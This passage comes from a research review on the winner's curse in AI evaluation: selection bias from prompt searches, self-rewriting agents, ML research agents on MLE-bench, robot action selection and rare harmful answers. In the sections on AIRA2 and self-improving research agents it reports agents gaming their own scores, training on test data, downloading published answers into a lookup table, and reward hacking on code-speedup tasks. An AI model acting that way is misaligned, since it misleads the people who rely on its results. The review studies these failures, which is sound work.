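The correction hardly matters when the winner is five points ahead, but it makes the interval almost useless when the winner is one task ahead. If a candidate is known to have scored above 84.8%, a score of 85% is quite plausible whether its true score is 84% or 60%, so the 85% is little evidence of which is true. Near ties are common in large groups. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner beats the runner-up by about 0.7 points on average.

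Andrews and colleagues recommend a *hybrid* interval unless the developer specifically needs a conditional guarantee. It starts with intervals wide enough to contain all the candidates' true scores at once with very high probability, such as 99.5%. It then applies the conditional method but allows only values inside the winner's wide interval. For 100 candidates, the wide interval extends 7.3 points either side of the winner's observed score, so the lower limit in the last row could not fall below 77.7%. However, the hybrid interval has only an unconditional guarantee, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out. It is also slightly wider than necessary when one candidate is clearly ahead, according to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024).

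Andrews and colleagues also applied the methods to estimates of how much growing up in the most promising neighbourhoods of 50 US areas would raise children's later incomes.

| Method | Average estimated gain (income percentiles) | Average width of 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

In simulations based on the same data, intervals from shrinkage with a bell-curve prior contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area. The true values in these simulations did not closely follow a bell curve.

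A correction can also show that selection alone doesn't explain a disappointing result. In the job-training trial, one site in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, but a later attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites found an average change of −$1,135. Simulations suggested that the best site's estimate would usually be too high in such a trial. Yet both corrections changed the San Jose estimate only slightly, so the winner's curse alone could not explain the failure to replicate it.

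These methods assume that errors roughly follow a bell curve and that the developer can estimate how they vary together. These assumptions are reasonable for averages over hundreds of tasks, but less so for small pass/fail tests. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found that the hybrid interval contained the true value too rarely in small samples with yes-or-no outcomes.

### SIREN and its repeated splits

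*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes SIREN, a method for developers who use software to search for better prompts or programs. SIREN combines repeated splitting with an interval.

1. The developer ends the search, freezes a shortlist of K candidates and takes n tasks that the search never used.
2. The method splits these tasks at random into a scoring half and a held-out half. The paper's main experiments do this ten times.
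3. In each split, every candidate gets a weight proportional to e^(score/τ), where the score comes from the scoring half and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The method applies the weights to the held-out scores and averages the results over all the splits.
4. A bootstrap gives the interval. The method works out how much each task contributed to the estimate, both through the held-out scores and by changing the weights. It multiplies the contributions by random draws from a bell curve and repeats this 2,000 times. Each task gets the same multiplier for every system under comparison, so the interval for a difference between systems allows for their shared tasks.

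The result estimates how well a candidate would do on new tasks if it were picked at random from the frozen shortlist, using the weights as probabilities. This differs from the top scorer's true score, and it doesn't cover what another run of the search might find.

The theory assumes that the n tasks are an independent random sample, that K and the number of splits stay fixed as n grows, and that the weights change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top scorer breaks the last assumption, because one task can change the winner when two candidates are nearly tied. In simulations with two candidates, 95% intervals for that rule contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time, while intervals for the smooth rule did so between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

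How much the rule favors higher scores depends heavily on τ. The main experiments use τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1, so a candidate that is 0.05 ahead gets only 5% more weight (e^0.05), and the rule is close to picking from the shortlist at random. With τ = 0.01, the same lead would give 148 times the weight.

This complicates the paper's main comparison, which covers 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and budget. On average, the top score differed from the smooth rule's reference value by 1.85 points, and SIREN's estimate differed from it by 0.24. Part of the 1.85-point gap arises because the top candidate really is better than a nearly equal mixture of the shortlist. When the paper compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN. But that comparison treats the observed results as the true scores, so it can't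 measure how far the winner's score would fall on new tasks.

A smaller experiment, in which one model answered law questions, did use new tasks. SIREN estimated 34.96% for its smooth rule, which scored 34.73% on 200 further tasks. Over ten runs of the search, the candidates it returned averaged 35.20% on those tasks, compared with 34.40% for the smooth rule. A developer who plans to deploy one chosen candidate would therefore learn more from a plain held-out score for that candidate than from SIREN's estimate.

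### When correction improves the decision

Berman and colleagues separate the overestimate from *regret*, their term for the value lost by choosing a lesser option. Subtracting an estimate of the bias from the winner's score leaves regret unchanged, but splitting the tasks raises it. For two candidates whose true scores differ by Δ,

average regret = Δ × Φ(−Δ/σ_d),

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the difference between their observed scores and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Choosing on half the tasks multiplies σ_d by √2. If the true scores are 80% and 82% and the errors are independent, a developer picks the worse candidate 21% of the time with 500 tasks and 28% with 250. Average regret rises from 0.42 points to 0.57.

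In the simulations by Berman and colleagues, no method was best for every purpose. One set modeled experiments on a commercial platform for testing web pages, where most changes had little or no effect. Cross-fitting gave the least biased scores and shrinkage gave the smallest squared errors, but picking the highest raw score gave the lowest regret. When one option was far ahead, the raw score was accurate enough for every purpose.

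Correction can improve a decision that depends on the size of the winner's score, such as whether to replace a system already in use. Suppose the current system has a known true score of 82%, and the challenger is the winner of the 100 candidates in the running example. The challenger's raw score averages 85.1%, but its true score averages only 81.2%. A developer who trusts the raw score will nearly always switch, losing about 0.8 points on average. One who switches only if the challenger also beats 82% on 500 fresh tasks will switch about 35% of the time and lose about 0.1 points on average. Always keeping the current system would avoid even that loss, so it would be sensible to require the challenger to beat 82% by a clear margin on the fresh tasks.

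Berman and colleagues warn that correction can also hinder such decisions. It usually makes the estimate more variable, so the developer may no longer be able to tell whether the challenger is better.

### Errors that a fresh test repeats

A fresh test removes the effect of luck but repeats any systematic error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examine decisions such as which city each refugee should settle in. Records show how each refugee fared only in the city where they settled, so analysts train a model to predict how they would have fared elsewhere. The analysts then use its predictions both to choose assignments and to estimate their benefit. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies with such predictions.

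Some analysts split the data and train one model to choose assignments and another to evaluate them. This makes the models' random errors independent, but the models may still share systematic errors, for example if both are too simple or both pull uncertain predictions towards zero. The first model then tends to choose assignments that look good because of these errors, and the second model repeats the errors. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation in which no policy could do better than random assignment, yet evaluation by predictive models still showed employment gains of around 60%.

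This result doesn't apply when a limited number of options are each scored by a simple average, as in an A/B test. An ordinary benchmark is similar, because every candidate attempts the tasks. The same problem could arise, however, if an AI model grades the answers and consistently gives higher scores to a certain style. Suppose this bias shifts the candidates' scores by different amounts, unrelated to quality, with a standard deviation of two points. In the running example, the winner's score would then be 6.3 points too high on average. A fresh test with the same grader would remove the 2.8 points due to luck but leave the 3.5 points due to the grader's bias. To detect this bias, the developer would need a more reliable check, such as having people grade a random sample of the winner's held-out answers.

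A fresh test of the same size is also likely to miss the same rare failures. If the risky candidate in the earlier example wins with no failures on 500 tasks, it still has a 61% chance of having none on 500 fresh ones. In that case, an interval based only on the variation in the fresh results would also miss the true value, because those results don't show the possible loss. If a candidate fails once in 100,000 tasks on average, a fresh test would need about 300,000 tasks, by the rule of three, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

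## Experiments that select on a small test and rescore on fresh tasks

Researchers can measure the overestimate by choosing a winner on a small selection test and then scoring it on a large held-out one. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026 with AI systems that produce their own candidates, either by rewriting prompts or by writing machine-learning programs. Their experiments measure average scores on ordinary tasks, so they can't show whether selection favours candidates with rare, harmful failures. The most detailed experiment used 600 held-out tasks, and a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks would still have a 55% chance of never appearing in them. If it did appear, it would count as one wrong answer, however much damage it would do in use.

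### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Litao Hu and Yutong Tang have small open Qwen models improve their own instructions. A run starts from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model sees the current instruction and four tasks it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The software scores all four on the selection test and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule called *greedy acceptance*. A full run has 20 rounds, so it tests about 80 candidates, all on the same selection tasks.

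The tasks come from three datasets and involve identifying the type of answer a question calls for (TREC), identifying the purpose of a bank customer's message (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). For the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before the first run and did eight runs with each size of selection test. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

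| Dataset and model size | Overestimate, 16 selection tasks | Overestimate, 256 selection tasks | Held-out gain, 16 selection tasks | Held-out gain, 256 selection tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

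The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the 16-task runs ended slightly worse than they began, although their selection scores rose by 12.5 points. On TREC, the overestimate with 256 tasks was less than a tenth of the overestimate with 16, a larger drop than the reduction in noise alone would explain. In the theory, real differences between candidates can also reduce the overestimate, and the TREC runs did find better instructions with 256 tasks. The GSM8K runs showed no clear improvement.

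Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out tasks in separate runs, and most were bad. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC 75% to 100% of first-round versions did. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and the average rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and dataset. Using a stronger model to write the new versions made little difference. Selection still helped, since only 19 of the 69 changes accepted in the main study's 16-task greedy runs lowered held-out accuracy.

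A one-sentence instruction leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Hu and Tang also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction. These are the runs described at the start, whose reported gains disappeared on held-out tasks. After seeing those results, Hu and Tang added four more runs per dataset, and the pattern held. Over all eight, the average reported gains with 16 tasks were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 tasks, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

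### How well the noise model predicted the overestimate

The formula for the overestimate predicts what share of a winner's lead is real. To check this, Hu and Tang took candidates that already had results on all 600 held-out tasks, picked the best of each round on a small random subset and rescored it on the rest. Across nine combinations of model, dataset and software, and subsets of 8 to 256 tasks, the predicted share differed from the observed one by 0.034 on average. Assuming that the true effects follow a bell curve raised that error to 0.064. With 16 tasks, the real share of the winner's lead over its round's average ranged from 1% to 51%. The predictions used data from the same runs, so this check shows that the statistical model describes the noise correctly, but not that a developer could have forecast the overestimate.

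A harder check used a prior from earlier pilot runs to predict how overstated the gains from accepted changes would be in the main study. The model strictly applies only to the 72 changes accepted in the first round, when no earlier decision had used the selection tasks.

| Selection tasks | Observed overstatement (points) | Predicted overstatement (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
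| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The predicted and observed figures agree well on average but not in individual settings. With 16 tasks, the prediction for Banking77 was 7.0 points and the observed figure was 12.9, while for the smaller model on TREC the prediction was 5.9 and the observed figure was 1.9. Each comparison rests on only four to six accepted changes, so some disagreement is expected.

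In later rounds, changes accepted over an already selected instruction overstated their gains by less than the model would predict for fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the overstatement was 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. A likely reason is that part of the current instruction's score comes from luck on these same tasks. A new version has to beat that inflated score, so unless it benefits from the same luck, it needs a real improvement or even better luck. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*, and their data are consistent with it but don't isolate it. The total overestimate still grew, from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten.

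Lock-in may even protect a run from harmful changes. In an exploratory comparison with three runs on each side, Hu and Tang drew new selection tasks for every round in one group and kept the same tasks in the other. The runs with new tasks accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 in the other group, but their final held-out gain was smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. When most proposals are harmful, each new test gives another harmful one a chance to pass by luck. The comparison is weak evidence, partly because the runs with new tasks also had fewer valid candidates in each round.

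### What shrinkage and a small fresh test achieved

Using only a run's own records, Hu and Tang estimated the reliability of its candidates' scores from how often the candidates disagreed on individual tasks. They then used this estimate to shrink each winner's lead over the average of its round. With 16 selection tasks, the raw leads were 5.0 points too large on average, while the shrunk leads came within 0.6 points of the held-out average. The correction is this accurate only on average, since a reliability estimate from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

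Correcting a run's total gain is harder. The next table compares three methods over 151 runs with 16 selection tasks. The true gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points. "Typical error" means the root-mean-square error.

| Estimate of the total gain | Extra task runs | Average bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on the selection test | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same, with shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
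| 16 fresh tasks | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh tasks | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh tasks | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average bias but was no more accurate than a fresh test of 16 tasks. Biases in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage overcorrected on TREC, where the first accepted changes were large real gains. It undercorrected on the other two datasets, where reusing the tasks had raised the scores of all candidates in a round together, which shrinkage can't correct.

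Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh tasks takes 128 task runs, a tenth of what the search uses, and cuts the typical error by almost two thirds. The result is still too imprecise to confirm a gain of a few points. The fresh test also loses its advantage when the selection test is large. With 256 selection tasks, the run's own report had a bias of 1.8 points, but its typical error was only 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-task fresh test.

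### Stricter rules for accepting a change

A stricter rule for accepting changes might stop small tests from letting harmful ones through, and Hu and Tang tried three. These rules act during the search, while SIREN, the method in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, is for reporting results after a search has ended. The first rule accepted a change only if it passed a standard significance test. The second chose the best candidate on half the tasks and required it to beat the current instruction on the other half. The third was a Bayesian rule that used the pilot runs as a prior and accepted a change only if its expected true gain was positive.

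None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 tasks, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. The split-and-confirm rule ended 1.6 points below, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The significance test accepted only three changes in 32 runs and gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points of held-out gain in the two TREC settings.

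The rules looked better when Hu and Tang tested them on single decisions, each with its own fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better. It accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. Better single decisions don't necessarily improve the result of a whole run, because reusing the tasks may already make greedy acceptance conservative, and a rule that rejects an early improvement also loses whatever later rounds would have built on it.

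### More candidates or more tasks

Hu and Tang also tested two widely available programs for improving prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2, and found that the best way to spend an evaluation budget differed between them. GEPA asks a model to reflect on failures and write new instructions. With a budget of 2,250 scored answers on TREC, it could build a pool of 91 candidates if it tested them on 16 tasks, but only nine if it used 256. The real gains were almost identical, at 18.5 points with 16 tasks and 19.0 with 256. On the selection test, however, the gains were 45.0 and 17.0 points, so a developer who saw only those scores would have thought the small test far better.

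MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions before searching among them, so a larger test doesn't reduce the number of candidates. Its chosen program gained 11.4 points on TREC with 256 tasks and 5.8 with 16, but the larger test required 16 times as many evaluations. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the inflation affects its selection scores but not the gains its developers reported. The noise model also predicted too small an overestimate for GEPA. Where the overestimate was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, probably because GEPA had already used the same tasks to decide which candidates entered its pool.

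*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) varies the number of candidates and tasks more systematically. It repeatedly draws K prompts (1 to 100) and n tasks (20 to 200) from stored tables of which prompts solved which tasks, then compares the winning prompt's score on the drawn tasks with its accuracy on the remaining data. The overestimate grew with K and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts. It reached 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 tasks on Subj, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences.

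By two different measures, a pool of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model added the least variety, the opposite of the expected result. Each counted on average as 0.017 to 0.041 of an independent candidate, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for handwritten prompts and paraphrases. Asking a model for another hundred prompts may therefore add much less to the search than a hundred independent ones would.

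In theory, shared errors make the overestimate smaller, and the paper's results suggest the same, although its abstract describes this correlation as inflating the bias. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent overcorrected so much that it did worse than no correction, while one based on the effective number matched or beat every alternative on mean squared error.

However, the effective number can't be used as K in the formula for the expected maximum. On 100 pass/fail tasks, one prompt's score has a standard deviation of at most five points, so four independent prompts could produce an average overestimate of only about five points. An overestimate of 8.8 points would take about 16 independent prompts. The effective number probably works in the paper's correction because such corrections use approximations like √(2 ln K), which are too high when K is small.

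The two models in this study have only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and performed simple classification, so the size of the bias may not carry over to the systems developers now deploy. Resampling the stored tables reproduced the bias of a live prompt search on all three datasets, so a developer with one complete table of results can estimate the bias without repeating the search. The same tables suggest that nearly all of a fixed budget should go to more tasks where prompts already score close to the maximum, but that testing more prompts keeps helping where there is still room to improve.

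### Agents that write machine-learning programs

Research agents search a much larger space than the space of possible prompts. MLE-bench gives an agent old contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The agent writes programs that train models, checks each program on validation data, and submits one for scoring on a hidden test set. It wins a medal if its test score would have placed high enough among the original human entrants. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), four agent designs each had 24 hours for each of 22 contests, and all four submitted the program with the highest validation score.

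For the baseline agent, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising over the 24 hours, while the rate on the test set levelled off and then fell slightly. When Toledo and colleagues instead picked each agent's final program by its test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, a large difference given that the best design won medals in about 47% of attempts.

They also let the test score guide the whole search. For two of the designs, this added nothing over using the score only for the final choice. For the other two, which always built on the current best program, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the possible gain. The agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted.

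The 9 to 13 points overstate what a better selection method could achieve, because the optimizer's curse affects this comparison too. Medals are based on the test score, so picking the program with the highest test score favors programs that were lucky on the test set. Even if all of an agent's programs were equally good, choosing by test score would win more medals. Toledo and colleagues also tried submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best result. This improved performance by about 10%, which is an overstatement for the same reason.

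### A fixed and hidden evaluation

Many of the same researchers later questioned whether the agents had overfitted, that is, fitted their programs to chance features of the validation data. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), they point out that each agent had chosen its own validation data and reported its own scores. A program could win because its split of the data was easy or its scoring code was wrong.

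One agent was predicting which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, or whether they had called it a tie. Its code stored the three outcomes as text but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the program predicted. No later program could beat that, so a search that relies on such scores would permanently keep an unremarkable model as its best candidate. This is a real case of the whole-run fault discussed in the theory.

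The new system, AIRA2, splits the labelled data once, before the search begins. Agents train on 80% of it. The system uses another 10% to guide the search and the last 10% only to choose the final program. It scores every program itself, and the agents see the scores but not the correct answers.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested it on 30 contests, measuring its percentile rank among the human entrants. Performance kept improving between 24 and 72 hours with the fixed and hidden evaluation, but stagnated without it. They report a benefit of 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, although the scores in their main results table imply 15.0 and 19.7.

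The paper attributes the earlier decline to noisy evaluation rather than memorization of the validation data. Its best evidence comes from choosing the final program using either the search data or the untouched 10%. If the agents had adapted their programs to peculiarities of the search data, choosing with the untouched 10% should have yielded noticeably better programs. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising even when the final program was chosen using the search data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) similarly investigates why overfitting stays small in ordinary machine-learning research, even though reusing validation data could in principle make it severe.

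This kind of noise still causes the optimizer's curse. When each program has its own validation split, some win partly because they got a lucky split. A fixed split gives every program the same easy and hard examples, so they share much of that luck and the overestimate shrinks.

The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from this, because the new evaluation also removed faulty scoring code and stopped agents from gaming their own scores. Its results don't contradict Hu and Tang's large overestimates from reused tasks, because Kaggle datasets often contain thousands of examples or more, so a tenth of one is usually a far larger test than 16 tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

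Hiding the answers works only if the agent can't find them elsewhere. On a separate set of 20 research problems, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. The researchers then read the code and found concerns about five of the 11, including training on test data and using models that had probably seen the problems before. On one set of financial questions, an agent got a perfect score, against a previous best of 78%, by downloading the published answers and building a lookup table. Testing it on more questions from the same public source would have given the same misleading result.

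### Research agents that rewrite their own code

Selection can also act on the research agent itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another. That code controls how a fixed language model searches, uses memory and checks its work. The system graded each new version by running it on a set of research tasks and scoring its solutions on held-out data. A version that beat the best grade so far became the starting point for the next rewrite.

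In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The number of acceptances alone is weak evidence of progress. If all 100 versions had been equally good and their grades had differed only by independent noise, new versions would still have set a record about four times on average, since 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is 4.2. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Some of the rise in the grade may also have come from a repair to one task's scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever one failed.

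Srikanth and colleagues got better evidence from four benchmarks that they had not used for selection. They tested the original agent, the best version from the first half of the run (number 47) and the final winner (number 85). Both later versions beat the original on all four benchmarks. The final winner also matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. One benchmark involved the numerical core of a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem that the selection tasks did not include.

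The final winner, version 85, was best on only two of the four benchmarks, and version 47 was better on the other two, including weather forecasting. This could be due to real differences between the benchmarks or to noise in the grades that put version 85 ahead. The benchmarks use different scales from the selection grade, so they can't show how much of the rise to 0.778 was luck. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false acceptance can derail the rest of a run, because every later rewrite builds on it.

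Version 85 penalised each score according to its distance from the top programs' median score, to correct for lucky scores when choosing among the programs it had written. The penalty preserved the programs' order, so it never changed the choice.

The researchers also checked for a failure that the selection grade didn't measure. They asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, then put the results into complete training programs to see whether the gains remained. They counted a case as reward hacking when an agent improved the isolated measurement without a matching improvement in real use. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for version 47, 32% for version 85, and 39% for the human-engineered agent.

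Selecting for a higher grade therefore didn't make hacking more common, as it might have if hacking had helped agents win. The test covered only 38 cases, and the final winner beat the human-engineered agent by about three. The fall from 55% to 32% is about twice its standard error if the cases are independent. Srikanth and colleagues couldn't identify which rewrites caused the fall, but version 85 reminds the model, each time it writes code, that its score will depend on hidden data.

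## Experiments on failures that the selection test misses

To test directly how selection affects rare failures, researchers would train many candidate models, pick the top scorer on a small selection test, and then run all the candidates on enough new tasks to count the failures that the selection test was too small to reveal. A search of work published up to December 2026 found no study that does all of this. The closest studies select among a robot's possible actions rather than among trained models, measure very rare failures without selecting anything, or compare many trained models on common failures.

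### Robot actions chosen with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that has to complete tasks such as putting an apple on a plate without breaking safety rules. At each decision, a trained model proposes K possible actions. A checker predicts what each action would do over the next five control steps and scores it for progress and for safety. The robot carries out the action with the highest average of the two scores. The study covered 60 tasks, with ten runs of each and values of K from 1 to 75.

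The checker was a physics simulator, so the researchers could make it perfect or give it known errors. One faulty version misplaced objects at random, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. These errors affected only the scores, because the robot always moved in the unaltered simulator.

One safeguard is to discard every action with a predicted violation and choose the remaining one that makes the most progress. An unsafe action then gets through only if the checker wrongly marked it as safe. Khattar and colleagues applied this rule to saved decisions from 40 of the tasks, using the checker that misplaced objects. The number of actually unsafe decisions rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates.

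Part of that rise may come from decisions that the count with five candidates left out. At 268 decisions, the checker marked all five candidates' actions as unsafe, so the rule chose nothing. With 75 candidates, the rule always had an action to choose. If about a quarter of those 268 decisions then led to an unsafe choice, they would account for the whole increase. The other two faulty checkers give cleaner evidence, because the researchers counted decisions under the ordinary averaging rule and left none out. As the number of candidates grew, unsafe actions that the checker had marked as safe rose from 17 to 50 with one of these checkers and from 16 to 42 with the other.

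Over all 60 tasks, however, runs with a violation became slightly less common.

| How the robot chose | Runs with a violation | Runs completed safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One action, no choice | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| Best of 75, faulty checkers | 9.1% | 47.0% |
| Best of 75, perfect checker | 4.5% | 49.8% |

Both results can hold because a violation can happen in two ways. The checker may miss it, or the checker may predict it correctly but give the action such a high progress score that it is chosen anyway. A larger set of candidates includes more alternatives to an action that the checker correctly marks as unsafe, so predicted violations should become rarer. It also creates more chances for an error that favours an unsafe action, so missed violations become more common. The 95 and 161 count only missed violations, while the percentages in the table count runs with either kind.

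In this experiment the two changes nearly cancelled out. If the runs are independent, the fall from 10.3% to 9.1% is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4 points. The gap between the faulty checkers and the perfect one is about four times its standard error. So the faulty checkers did harm mainly by losing most of the safety improvement that choosing among 75 actions could have brought.

Some groups of tasks did become more dangerous with more candidates. In the hardest tasks involving people, when the checker overestimated the arm's strength, violations rose from 10% of runs with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. With 18 runs per task instead of ten, the rise was from 13% to 20%. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, so the groups probably show the effect at its strongest.

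They also tried choosing at random among the candidates, with higher scores more likely to win. At K = 75 this cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for the checker that modelled the arm as too weak, and from 9.5% to 7.2% for the one that modelled it as too strong. These are the better results from four degrees of randomness, so luck may have made the reductions look slightly larger. A second remedy changed the weights on progress and safety to maximise the true average score of the chosen actions. For the checker that misplaced objects, the fitted weight on safety was zero, presumably because its safety predictions were unreliable. Violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

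The experiment concerns selection among actions, not among trained models. A robot makes thousands of such choices, each with new candidates, while a developer chooses a model once and its faults remain. The violations were also common, and the checker missed them because it misjudged them, not because the test was too short. The experiment therefore fits the earlier Goodhart results on imperfect scores better than it fits failures that a test never sampled.

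The problem is similarly concentrated in selection among written answers. Gui and colleagues tested whether limiting the number of answers would help. For each of their 65 combinations of reward model and task set, they chose a limit on one half of the data and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. The limit clearly helped in only nine of the 130 trials, eight of which used the same programming benchmark.

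### Failures that appear after thousands of answers

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so one harmless answer is weak evidence that the request is safe. Angell and colleagues tested 313 harmful requests, such as asking for help writing a deceptive email, without using tricks to get round safety training. For each request, they compared a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

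| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to five requests. With more samples, Llama at first looked safer, but after about 1,000 samples per request it had given a harmful answer to more requests than Qwen had. A developer who compared the two models on a few answers per request could therefore have wrongly ranked Llama as safer over 1,000 samples.

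The measure counts a request that gets a harmful answer once in 5,000 tries the same as one that gets a harmful answer half the time. A share of 74.0% therefore doesn't mean that most answers were harmful, and a model with fewer vulnerable requests could still give more harmful answers in use. The share can also only rise as more answers are sampled.

A second AI model judged the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, even a very accurate judge could distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests with only harmless answers would appear to have a harmful one. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge was much more accurate than that, because only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer. Even if all those flags were false alarms, the judge's error rate would be about one in 50,000, and the same rate could explain only 17.9% of requests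 for the other models. However, Llama's answers may be harder to judge, so 17.9% is not a firm upper limit.

Small changes in wording also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases for each of 309 requests and estimated how often each paraphrase would produce a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about one in eight million, but for one paraphrase it was 28%. The optimizer's curse applies to that estimate as well, because it was the highest of the 25. The researchers checked the paraphrases with the highest estimates by sampling answers directly, and these paraphrases did produce harmful answers after fewer samples.

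### Estimating rare failures with importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing answers from a different source, in which failures are more common, and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the other source gives it. Each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x), and each harmless one as zero. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the model's true failure rate, because

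Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) = Σ p(x) × h(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The source must be able to produce every harmful answer that the model can.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers. A sample of 500 would show no failures 95% of the time. If the other source fails once in ten answers and makes each failing answer 1,000 times as likely, 500 samples contain about 50 failures. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. In tests by Angell and colleagues, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to a model's internals, so outside testers usually can't apply it to commercial systems. The comparison is informative only for failure rates down to about one in 10,000, because direct sampling seldom detects rarer failures.

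The method works badly if the other source rarely produces one kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the weights p(x)/q(x) can then become enormous and the estimate can collapse. In the example above, suppose half of the model's failures are of a kind that the other source produces only once in a million answers. A sample of 500 will almost always miss them and give an estimate of one in 20,000. In about one sample in 2,000, such a failure will appear and raise the estimate to roughly one in ten. The estimates are right on average but nearly always too low, like the average losses in a test with a heavy tail.

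A developer who estimates the failure rates of many models in this way and keeps the model with the lowest estimate will tend to favour one whose failures the sampling source misses. Even if the method covers every kind of failure, the lowest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too low.

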